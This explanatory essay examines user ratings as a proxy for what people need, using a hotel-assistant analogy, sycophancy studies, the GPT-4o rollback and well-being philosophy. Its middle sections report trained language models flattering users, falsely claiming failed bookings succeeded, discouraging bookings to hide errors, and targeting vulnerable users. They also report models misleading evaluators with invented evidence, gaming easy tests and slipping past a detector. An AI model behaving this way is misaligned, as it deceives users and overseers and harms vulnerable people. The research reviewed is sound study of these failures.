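In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the others to say that their preferred assistant gave the most useful advice.

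People preferred the sycophantic assistant here, but participants in Naveed and Fain's experiment didn't rate the sycophantic personas above the baseline. The difference between the baselines may explain this. Naveed and Fain used the model's ordinary behaviour, which was already agreeable, while Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral assistant by running each reply through the model a second time to remove any validation. Both results would make sense if people dislike an assistant that is less agreeable than usual but gain little from one that is more agreeable. This is only a guess, because the researchers also used different models and tasks.

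In another experiment, 391 people discussed a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant and rated several kinds of support separately. The sycophantic assistant scored higher for understanding and care, for recognising their strengths, and for giving them certainty about what to do. The two scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. So people can distinguish comfort from information when asked about each. A single satisfaction score combines the two, so the assistant that gives more comfort scores higher.

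In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, often about doubtful choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each conversation, people with the sycophantic assistant found it more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to follow its advice than people with the neutral one. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with others.

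A rating at the end of each conversation would have captured the comfort but missed this later downside. The downside was small, though, and it was one of the study's exploratory measures rather than a main one. It was also a feeling that people reported, so the study doesn't establish whether anyone's friendships or decisions turned out worse. The study found no difference between the assistants in people's emotional well-being.

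Ratings are harder to rely on when a user asks for advice about a quarrel, because the assistant hears only one side and bad advice may hurt the other person. Naveed and Fain report that Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Science*) found that sycophantic AI made people more confident of their own position in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. The user may leave such a conversation very satisfied, and the rating won't include the view of the other person, who might judge the advice differently.

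The size of this danger is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a related experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral assistant. They chose a neutral assistant for comparison to separate the effect of affirming people from the effect of not challenging them. Failing to challenge people may do more damage than praising them, but the results may also differ because the two experiments measured different things.

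### When can people judge what they received?

Ratings are most informative when people can observe the quality they are rating before they rate it. A patient knows whether the nurse explained her medicines, and a hotel guest knows whether the shower was cold. People can also report events accurately. In two studies in Doyle and colleagues' review, patients' accounts of harmful events in hospital tended to agree with their medical records.

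Patients may be less reliable about what an event means. In a third study in the review, medical reviewers accepted only 2% of patient-reported errors as real clinical errors, and attributed most of the others to misunderstandings or to behaviour or communication problems. Reviewers may be lenient towards other doctors. Communication problems also matter, and patients see them first-hand, so a hospital that discarded the other 98% of reports would lose a lot of useful information.

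Some people check an AI assistant's accuracy too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments discussing ChatGPT. Users caught the chatbot flattering them when they already knew the answer, when they compared its reply with another source, or when it contradicted itself after they rephrased a question. One user proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and the chatbot supported all of them. These checks take knowledge or effort, and most people who ask a question don't already know the answer. Because the researchers searched for posts about flattery, the study can't show how many people never notice it.

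Ratings are much less informative about benefits that arrive later. The guest whose taxi is booked for half past eight can't judge the booking until she knows whether roadworks will delay her, and a patient can't report on a survey whether a treatment shortened his life. Ratings are also a poor measure of technical quality, even after a long wait. A guest who stays a year may never find out whether the fire doors work, and few patients can judge whether their scan was necessary. In both cases, people rate what they did notice, such as how confident and friendly the staff seemed.

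Ratings are even less reliable when a benefit is unwelcome, because the better service can get the lower rating. Fenton and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes have to raise subjects that may upset patients, such as drug use, a missed treatment or the risks of a test the patient wants. A doctor who avoids these conversations may get a better score that day. The hotel's assistant has the same problem when a guest asks for a taxi that will make her miss her train. She may find the assistant difficult if it objects, but give it a 10 at check-out if it agrees.

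It is unclear how much telling the truth has to lower satisfaction ratings. Fenton and colleagues cite studies in which patients stayed satisfied without getting what they asked for, because the doctor took time to address the worry behind the request. Those visits lasted longer, which is a real burden in a busy clinic. An AI assistant could spend the extra time more easily. But Naveed and Fain's objective persona was also instructed to be respectful, and its ratings fell anyway, so a developer can't assume that an instruction to be polite will keep ratings up.

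## What do language models learn from users' approval?

In the experiments above, people gave lower ratings to the assistant that corrected them than to the ones that didn't. A language model trained on such ratings might therefore learn to agree with users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether training data rewards agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had picked the more helpful of two, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which fitted the user's beliefs better. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being picked. No single feature changed it by more than about 6%. Fitting the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of being picked, but truthfulness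 also helped.

However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. For *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of cases and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' replies to their own questions, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built from the choices of annotators in five countries. In all three, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right.

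The exceptions matter for a thumbs-up button. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Hotel guests rating their own conversations are more like the voters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer it. But a model may still learn to associate agreement with reward in general from examples in which the agreement was mostly deserved.

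### Training on thumbs

Developers have to pay annotators, whereas users rate responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns when a developer trains it directly on this kind of approval. They simulated the users because repeatedly releasing a changing model to real people would have been expensive and, for some topics, possibly unethical.

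The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings levelled off. The training method was a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which uses single replies marked good or bad. It therefore suits thumbs data better than standard RLHF, which needs comparisons between replies.

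The simulated users came from four environments, with about 130,000 opening situations between them:

| Environment | The user | What the user rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket | Replies that didn't mention an error | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |
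| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Conversations in which they tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice about what to do. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for more of them. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

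### The booking that failed

The booking environment is the closest to the hotel's assistant. In one example, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for her parents' anniversary. The assistant asks for the date and theatre, then calls a booking tool, which returns an error because it can't connect to its database. The user sees the assistant's messages but not the tool's output. If the assistant reports the error, she tends to give a low rating.

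The model learned to avoid giving the bad news. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. It also learned to act as if it had never called the tool and to ask for more information. Lang and colleagues' analysis of hidden failures left out false claims, but this model learned to make them because users approved of its answers.

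Researchers have experimented with training on ratings given in hindsight. If the hotel's assistant lied to a guest about booking her taxi, a rating collected the next day would reflect the lie. It is harder to catch the assistant discouraging a guest from making a booking this way. A guest whom the assistant talked out of a boat trip may spend a pleasant day at the pool and never learn that the booking system was down.

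The set-up may have made discouragement easier to learn. The error messages included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which a model could take as a hint to change the subject. But the model behaved well with the same instruction before training, so the instruction can't explain the whole change. The tool also failed every time, whereas a real assistant could usually earn approval by making the booking.

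### Finding the 2%

Not everyone who asks a chatbot about a gambling habit will reward it for encouraging the habit, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy-talk users into two groups. Susceptible users rated harmful support highly, and the model could read background notes that described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users didn't reward harmful support, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

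Suppose, as an invented example, that most users rate candid advice 7 and encouragement 3, while susceptible users rate candid advice 4 and encouragement 9. A model would then get the highest ratings by giving candid advice to most users and encouragement to susceptible ones.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone candid advice | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 |
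| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 7.04 |

Encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average rating by a tenth of a point, whereas encouraging everyone would lower it sharply. A manager would hardly notice a gain that small, but the training algorithm may respond to it strongly because it learns from the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. If encouraged users always gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could make up almost a third of the top sixteenth that counted as thumbs-up.

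The model also learned to target susceptible users without a description of anyone's character. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were susceptible and the researchers varied the clues. When the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target them even faster. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model had to tell the groups apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

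Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, though it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A hotel's assistant may have access to a guest's language, past stays and earlier complaints. Any of these could serve as a signal for whom to target, as favourite colour did, if it predicted which guests give good ratings without getting what they need.

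### Two remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. The data came from two public datasets of replies that people had preferred or rejected. Harmful behaviour in therapy-talk fell only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set.

The researchers' other remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction or a written list of principles. They also tried having it rate harm from 1 to 5 and removing anything above 2. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

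In the booking environment, the judge could see the tool's output, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The model no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which the judge often let through. The steering is arguably worse for the developer than the lies, which users would probably have discovered eventually.

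The filter failed differently in therapy-talk and political-questions. The judge removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained looked much less harmful than the model's usual output. But some were borderline, and training on them was enough to teach the model behaviour that the judge would have rejected. So checking every training example doesn't guarantee an acceptable model, even if the judge makes few obvious mistakes.

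The usual tests might not reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of therapy-talk users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm to susceptible users, so a developer could be falsely reassured. Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it wouldn't necessarily alert a developer.

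### Would real users have the same effect?

No real person rated anything in these experiments, which is their main limitation. In most environments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the model in training and the simulated user, so the two may have shared blind spots that people don't have. The researchers also designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They admit that the action-advice environment is unrealistic, because harmful choices there lead to good experiences and higher ratings.

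The researchers' defence is that a few such users are enough. Some people like hearing that they are right, and nobody can mark an assistant down for an error they can't see. The result for the 2% makes this argument reasonable, but the researchers had also made those users' reactions consistent. Real ratings are noisier and most conversations get none, which might make a small group harder for the algorithm to find. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce deception and targeting from ordinary-looking feedback, but not how often it would do so in a commercial product.

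In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide some of the missing evidence from people. They gave models standard RLHF training and asked 45 evaluators to judge replies from before and after the training. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a computer program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to check it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, so they had a reason to look for errors.

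The researchers trained one question-answering model on earlier evaluators' judgements of the same kind of task, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They lacked enough human ratings to do the same for programming. They noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each program. The table gives the results.

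| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Wrong replies that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgements of the same task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy program tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

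After training, the question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong answers, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One cited made-up economic figures, which persuaded the evaluator to agree. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and passed all three to five of the evaluators' tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program but not the original model's, even though the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58.3%.

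The evaluators were still careful. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct replies. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The researchers then tried a detection method that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model trained for approval.

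The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were short of time. They were also judging answers to someone else's questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about flattery or targeting. But it does remove one doubt about the simulations, because training the models on imperfect signals of approval made real people worse at noticing errors, even though nobody had designed the training to do that.

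### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so obviously that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

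OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory (what it keeps from earlier conversations) and used fresher training data.

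Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compare a small group of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one, and the small group seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It decided to launch the model based on the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

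The A/B tests weren't a fully independent check, because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the training had just pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up. A hotel would have the same problem if it trained its assistant on guest ratings and then used guest ratings to judge the training. OpenAI credits only the testers with noticing the problem with the model, and they couldn't quantify it.

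The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is sure about this sequence of events but less sure about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to tip the model into sycophancy. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and it says user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

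An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately could together favor flattery. Suppose a candid reply gets 7 from the main reward and a flattering one gets 5, while their predicted thumbs ratings are 6 and 9. If the developer adds the thumbs rating at half weight, the candid reply still wins, by 10 to 9.5. If a different change lowers the candid reply's main reward to 6 and the thumbs rating isn't used, the candid reply also wins, by 6 to 5. A developer who tested each change separately would therefore approve both, but with both in place, the flattering reply wins by 9.5 to 9.

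Other accounts describe the cause with more confidence. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, said without qualification that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that OpenAI gave heavier weight to user satisfaction and optimised for immediate gratification. This explanation is plausible, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports results for the same model trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal and how much from the other changes.

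OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give its testers' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In the shorter post, it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when collecting and using feedback. It would keep using feedback from users, which it still called critical to its decisions.

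### What developers have changed since

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It didn't explain the change in how it used feedback. OpenAI said it cared less about time spent in the app than about whether people had done what they came for, which is close to the definition of need used here. But it also tracks whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

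Bad advice is less likely to get a return visit than a thumbs-up, because by then the user has had time to find out whether the advice worked. But flattery may also bring users back. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the model that gave them again.

Three days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the company's next main model, described a more specific remedy. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy, using conversations like those on ChatGPT, and made the score part of the training reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users.

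These are large improvements, and the second result comes from actual use. But the sycophancy score is also a proxy. If the company used similar scoring to train and test the model, some of the improvement could come from the model avoiding what counts as flattery under that scoring, much as the booking model moved from lying to nudging.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5's slower reasoning version on a problem much like the failed booking. It gave the model tasks the model couldn't complete, including some where a tool was switched off or returned an error, and rewarded it for saying so. In a test with broken browsing tools, the model answered deceptively 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The method works because OpenAI broke the tools on purpose and so knew the right answer. A hotel could do the same with a dummy booking system, but only for failures it had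 thought of.

OpenAI also used user approval to train ChatGPT's router, the component that decided whether the fast or the slower model should answer. The company said it continuously trained the router on how often users preferred the responses, when they switched models, and measured correctness. Approval can do less damage there than in training the assistant itself, because the router only chooses between models. But the router could still learn to send users to whichever model is more pleasant.

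By October 2026, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, mentions at least 13 lawsuits alleging that the model caused harm. It also cites two outside studies that found improvement. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results make it less likely that OpenAI's figures reflect only its own scoring, but they don't show which training change was responsible.

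Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria, but the criteria can bring the problem back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values that sound good but might lead a judge to reward flattery, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges whose criteria either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising them had produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A hotel that tells its judge to reward "warmth" should still check how the judge scores replies to a guest who is wrong about her train.

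The same team found a larger effect without further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Earlier conversation containing personal details also raised it, even when the details belonged to somebody else, while long impersonal text slightly lowered it. These results support OpenAI's suspicion about memory. However, the researchers wrote the test messages to draw agreement from each user's assistant, so the rise in ordinary conversations could be smaller. Even if the hotel trained its assistant without guest ratings, the assistant could still become more agreeable once it can read a guest's file.

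## Who decides what a guest needs?

Calling a rating a proxy assumes that a guest has a need apart from her approval, and she might dispute that. Suppose the guest in the cold room stops minding once the assistant tells her what to expect of an old building in January. She sleeps under two blankets and gives the hotel a 9, although its records show a vacant warm room. If her need is what she would still want after learning all the relevant facts, the hotel probably failed her. She thinks it didn't, and she has some claim to judge her own stay.

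Anyone who trusts the records over a guest's own account risks paternalism, which means overriding people's judgement for their own good. A manager who relied heavily on the records might wake a contented guest at eleven to move her upstairs.

The manager can judge that the heating failed without waking the guest, which easily answers part of this worry. But a training algorithm acts on whatever judgement it receives as a reward. A developer who stops using guests' approval has to replace it with somebody else's idea of a good night.

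### Four accounts of one cold night

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to things like money, which are good only as a means. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Some desire theories count a person's actual desires and others count informed desires, so there are four views to compare.

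For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If the guest was as comfortable under two blankets as she would have been upstairs, and felt as well the next day, she lost nothing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured pleasures and pains by their duration as well as their intensity. An hour of shivering at four in the morning therefore counts in full, even if she has forgotten it by check-out. Critics of hedonism imagine an "experience machine" that gives people a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests they care about more than how life feels.

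If actual desires count, how well off the guest is depends on whether she gets what she wants, not on how she feels. A guest who still wants a warm room is worse off without one, even if she has cheerfully given up on getting it. But if the assistant's remark ended the desire, she no longer has a desire to satisfy, so under this account the assistant can be rewarded for talking her out of it.

An account based on informed desires avoids that result, because she would have wanted the room upstairs if she had known about it. The definition of need used here is based on this account. Its weakness is that nobody can ask a guest what she would want if she were informed. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that stricter conditions on which desires count increase the risk of overriding people's actual desires. It also argues that highly idealised preferences can't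 guide a planner in practice.

On an objective-list theory, some things, perhaps including sleep, health and knowledge, are good for her whether or not she wants them. If the cold made her lose an hour's sleep, she was worse off in that respect, even if she wouldn't mind after learning all the facts. This theory is the most open to the charge of paternalism.

All four accounts treat her rating of 9 as a proxy for what is good for her. Even a hedonist uses it only as evidence of how the night felt. The accounts disagree about what the rating stands for and how inaccurate it was.

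### Getting used to the cold

Suppose instead that the assistant told her nothing misleading, but she has spent thirty years in cold hotel rooms and no longer expects heating. Her preference is adaptive. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines an adaptive preference as one formed in response to circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back desires to what seems possible. The informed-guest test does not detect such preferences.

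The philosopher Jon Elster argued that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous, because they result from people's circumstances rather than their own choice. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more concerned about injustice. If poor people have learned to want little, a government that aims only to satisfy their wants can leave them poor. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women who were asked what had changed most after a government programme and answered in chorus, "We are cleaner now." The programme had challenged what they were used to accepting. She argues that a theory based only on preferences leaves no way to examine how habit, fear and low expectations distort people's wishes.

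Sen (2002), in *Health*, finds a similar problem in health statistics when he contrasts patients' own view of their health with what doctors observe. People reported more illness in the United States than in the Indian state of Kerala, and more in Kerala than in Bihar. Yet Bihar had poor medical care and low life expectancy, while people in Kerala lived longest of any Indian state. Sen still gives patients' views priority on what they can sense directly. By the same reasoning, a guest knows best whether she felt cold, but not necessarily whether a hotel should have been warmer.

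Researchers can measure such standards by asking people to rate the same imaginary service. In *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries*, Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues (2026) asked 18,312 people who had recently used health care to rate a description of a plainly bad doctor's visit. Overall, 16.1% called it fair or better, and the share ranged from 6.3% in the United Kingdom to 41.1% in South Korea.

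These differences affect how strongly a good rating indicates good care. Suppose people rate their own care by the same standards, and everyone who receives good care calls it fair or better. A rating of fair or better would then be about 16 times as likely after good care as after bad care in the United Kingdom, but only 2.4 times as likely in South Korea.

*Expectations of healthcare quality*, an internet survey of 17,996 people in 12 low- and middle-income countries in 2017, found much lower standards. Of the respondents, 53% rated descriptions of poor care as good or better, compared with about 8% in the later survey, though the descriptions and samples differed. The odds of doing so were 2.2 times as high among people without formal schooling as among university graduates. They were about 1.5 times as high among people who had experienced discrimination in health care as among those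 who hadn't, which fits the idea that bad treatment lowers standards. But some people may simply not know what good care involves.

### Outsiders misjudge too

A good rating is weaker evidence when expectations are low, but that doesn't show that an outsider would judge better. Lewis and colleagues also described an adequate visit, and classed 64.4% of people as having high expectations because they rated it below "very good". More than half of those people had called it "good". The researchers didn't count "good" as a positive rating because people often use it as a neutral default. If they had, the share with high expectations would have been about 30%.

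Outsiders can also assume that people like a situation they have merely accepted. Some philosophers argue that the deprived people in Nussbaum's examples have only taken the best deal available, and would choose better conditions if anyone offered them. A guest who books the cheapest room in January may hate the cold but would rather save the £40. An observer who concludes that hardship has distorted her wishes would be wrong, and taking the cheap room away would make her worse off.

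Scaling back one's desires isn't always a defect, either. The Stoics recommended it, and someone who has stopped wanting a sea view she can't afford may be better off for it. IEA's *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, a think-tank post, contrasts Sen's position with the traditional liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. The liberal view is hard to defend for the guest who never heard about the third floor, but much stronger for the one who knew about it and preferred to save £40.

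### If the assistant can change what she wants

Experience changes people's preferences slowly and without aiming at a rating, but a system that people judge by their preferences has a reason to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction could instead soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly.

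The standard model of a decision problem has one fixed reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same event can then have several values, and the developer has to choose which ones to add up.

Suppose a guest stays five nights. On arrival, she values a warm night at 6, a cold night at 1, and a cold night with a lecture on the benefits of cold air at 0. After the lecture, she values cold nights at 9 and warm ones at 3. The assistant can either keep her room warm for the whole stay or lecture her on the first night and leave the heating off.

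| Whose preferences count | Warm room | Lecture and cold room |
|---|---|---|
| The guest on arrival | 30 | 4 |
| The guest on each night | 30 | 36 |
| The guest at check-out | 30 | 45 |

Using her preferences at check-out gives the assistant the most freedom to influence her. The lecture would win by 9 to 6 even on a one-night stay, because it changes her into someone who approves of having been lectured. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF comes closest to this option, since people judge a reply after it may have persuaded them. A check-out survey has the same weakness. Asking again a month later wouldn't help if she still believed the lecture.

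The lecture still scores higher on any stay of four nights or more if each night is counted by that night's preferences, which looks fairer. The gains on later nights outweigh the first night's loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple model in which a person's preferences can change only once. If the system can get a higher long-run average score from the changed person than from the original one, it does better by changing her, given a long enough period. Making the system short-sighted removes this incentive but leaves others. Clickbait, for example, gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

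Her preferences on arrival favour the warm room, but following them no longer seems right if she changes her mind for a good reason. She might open a window on the first night and discover that she sleeps better in cool air. An assistant that still followed her arrival preferences would keep the heating on for four more nights, each now worth 3 to her instead of 9. Following arrival preferences can also preserve the effects of earlier manipulation. If the lecture worked last year and the hotel records her preferences at the start of each stay, this year's assistant will treat her liking for the cold as the preference to serve. If she began to doubt that preference, the assistant would have a reason to talk her back into it.

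Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. One uses the preferences the guest would have had without the system. This protects her from the lecture but gives an assistant no credit for teaching her something useful that she wouldn't have learned alone. Another allows only actions that every version of her would find at least as good as the system doing nothing, which in the hotel means a cold room and no lecture. The guest on arrival objects to the lecture, and the guest she could become objects to the warm room, so the assistant may do neither. The rule guards against harm, but here it keeps her in a cold room because of preferences she doesn't have yet.

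The calculation would be the same whether the lecture was sound advice about sleep or made up to save on heating, but most people would approve only of the first. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the same influence in their own examples can look desirable under a different story with the same numbers. A developer therefore can't decide which preferences count from their strength and timing alone, and must also consider how the guest came to have them. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

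### Values off the rack

A score can also change what people want without anyone persuading them. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, tells of a couple who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend on holiday because they hadn't reached their daily step counts. Value capture happens when someone with rich or half-formed values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and starts making decisions by it without adapting it. Using a number as a tool isn't value capture if the person checks it against what they care about and drops it when it stops helping.

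A manager who treats the score as the goal, a mistake called surrogation, can be captured in this way even if she sincerely says she cares about guests' rest. A guest who always books the top-rated hotel can be captured too, and may never find out that she would rather have a quiet room than a grand lobby.

It is hard to say what is wrong with value capture, because people often choose it. They buy step counters to motivate themselves, and everyone gets their values partly from other people. Nguyen is undecided about whether value capture violates autonomy, and argues instead that people do better when they adjust their values in response to how life goes under them, noticing, for instance, what bores or absorbs them. An institution designs its metric to be easy to count and compare across many people, so a person who adopts it unchanged gives up that adjustment, even if they chose the metric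 freely. The same argument counts against replacing ratings with a chain-wide list of objective goods, which would be just as ready-made.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it unclear what. A proxy leaves things out by definition, and that may be acceptable if it makes a decision possible. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and reconstructs the case against it in two steps: maximising the proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level, and that is bad.

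The first step is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes. Neth rejects the condition they use to support the second. It rules out any scale of value with a lowest point, although proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. It also guarantees harm only where omitted things can fall far enough, unlike the hotel's repairs. Neth proposes two replacements:

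- **Minimal Balance:** every best achievable outcome keeps at least one omitted thing above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted thing is above its minimum now, and any achievable outcome that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the present.

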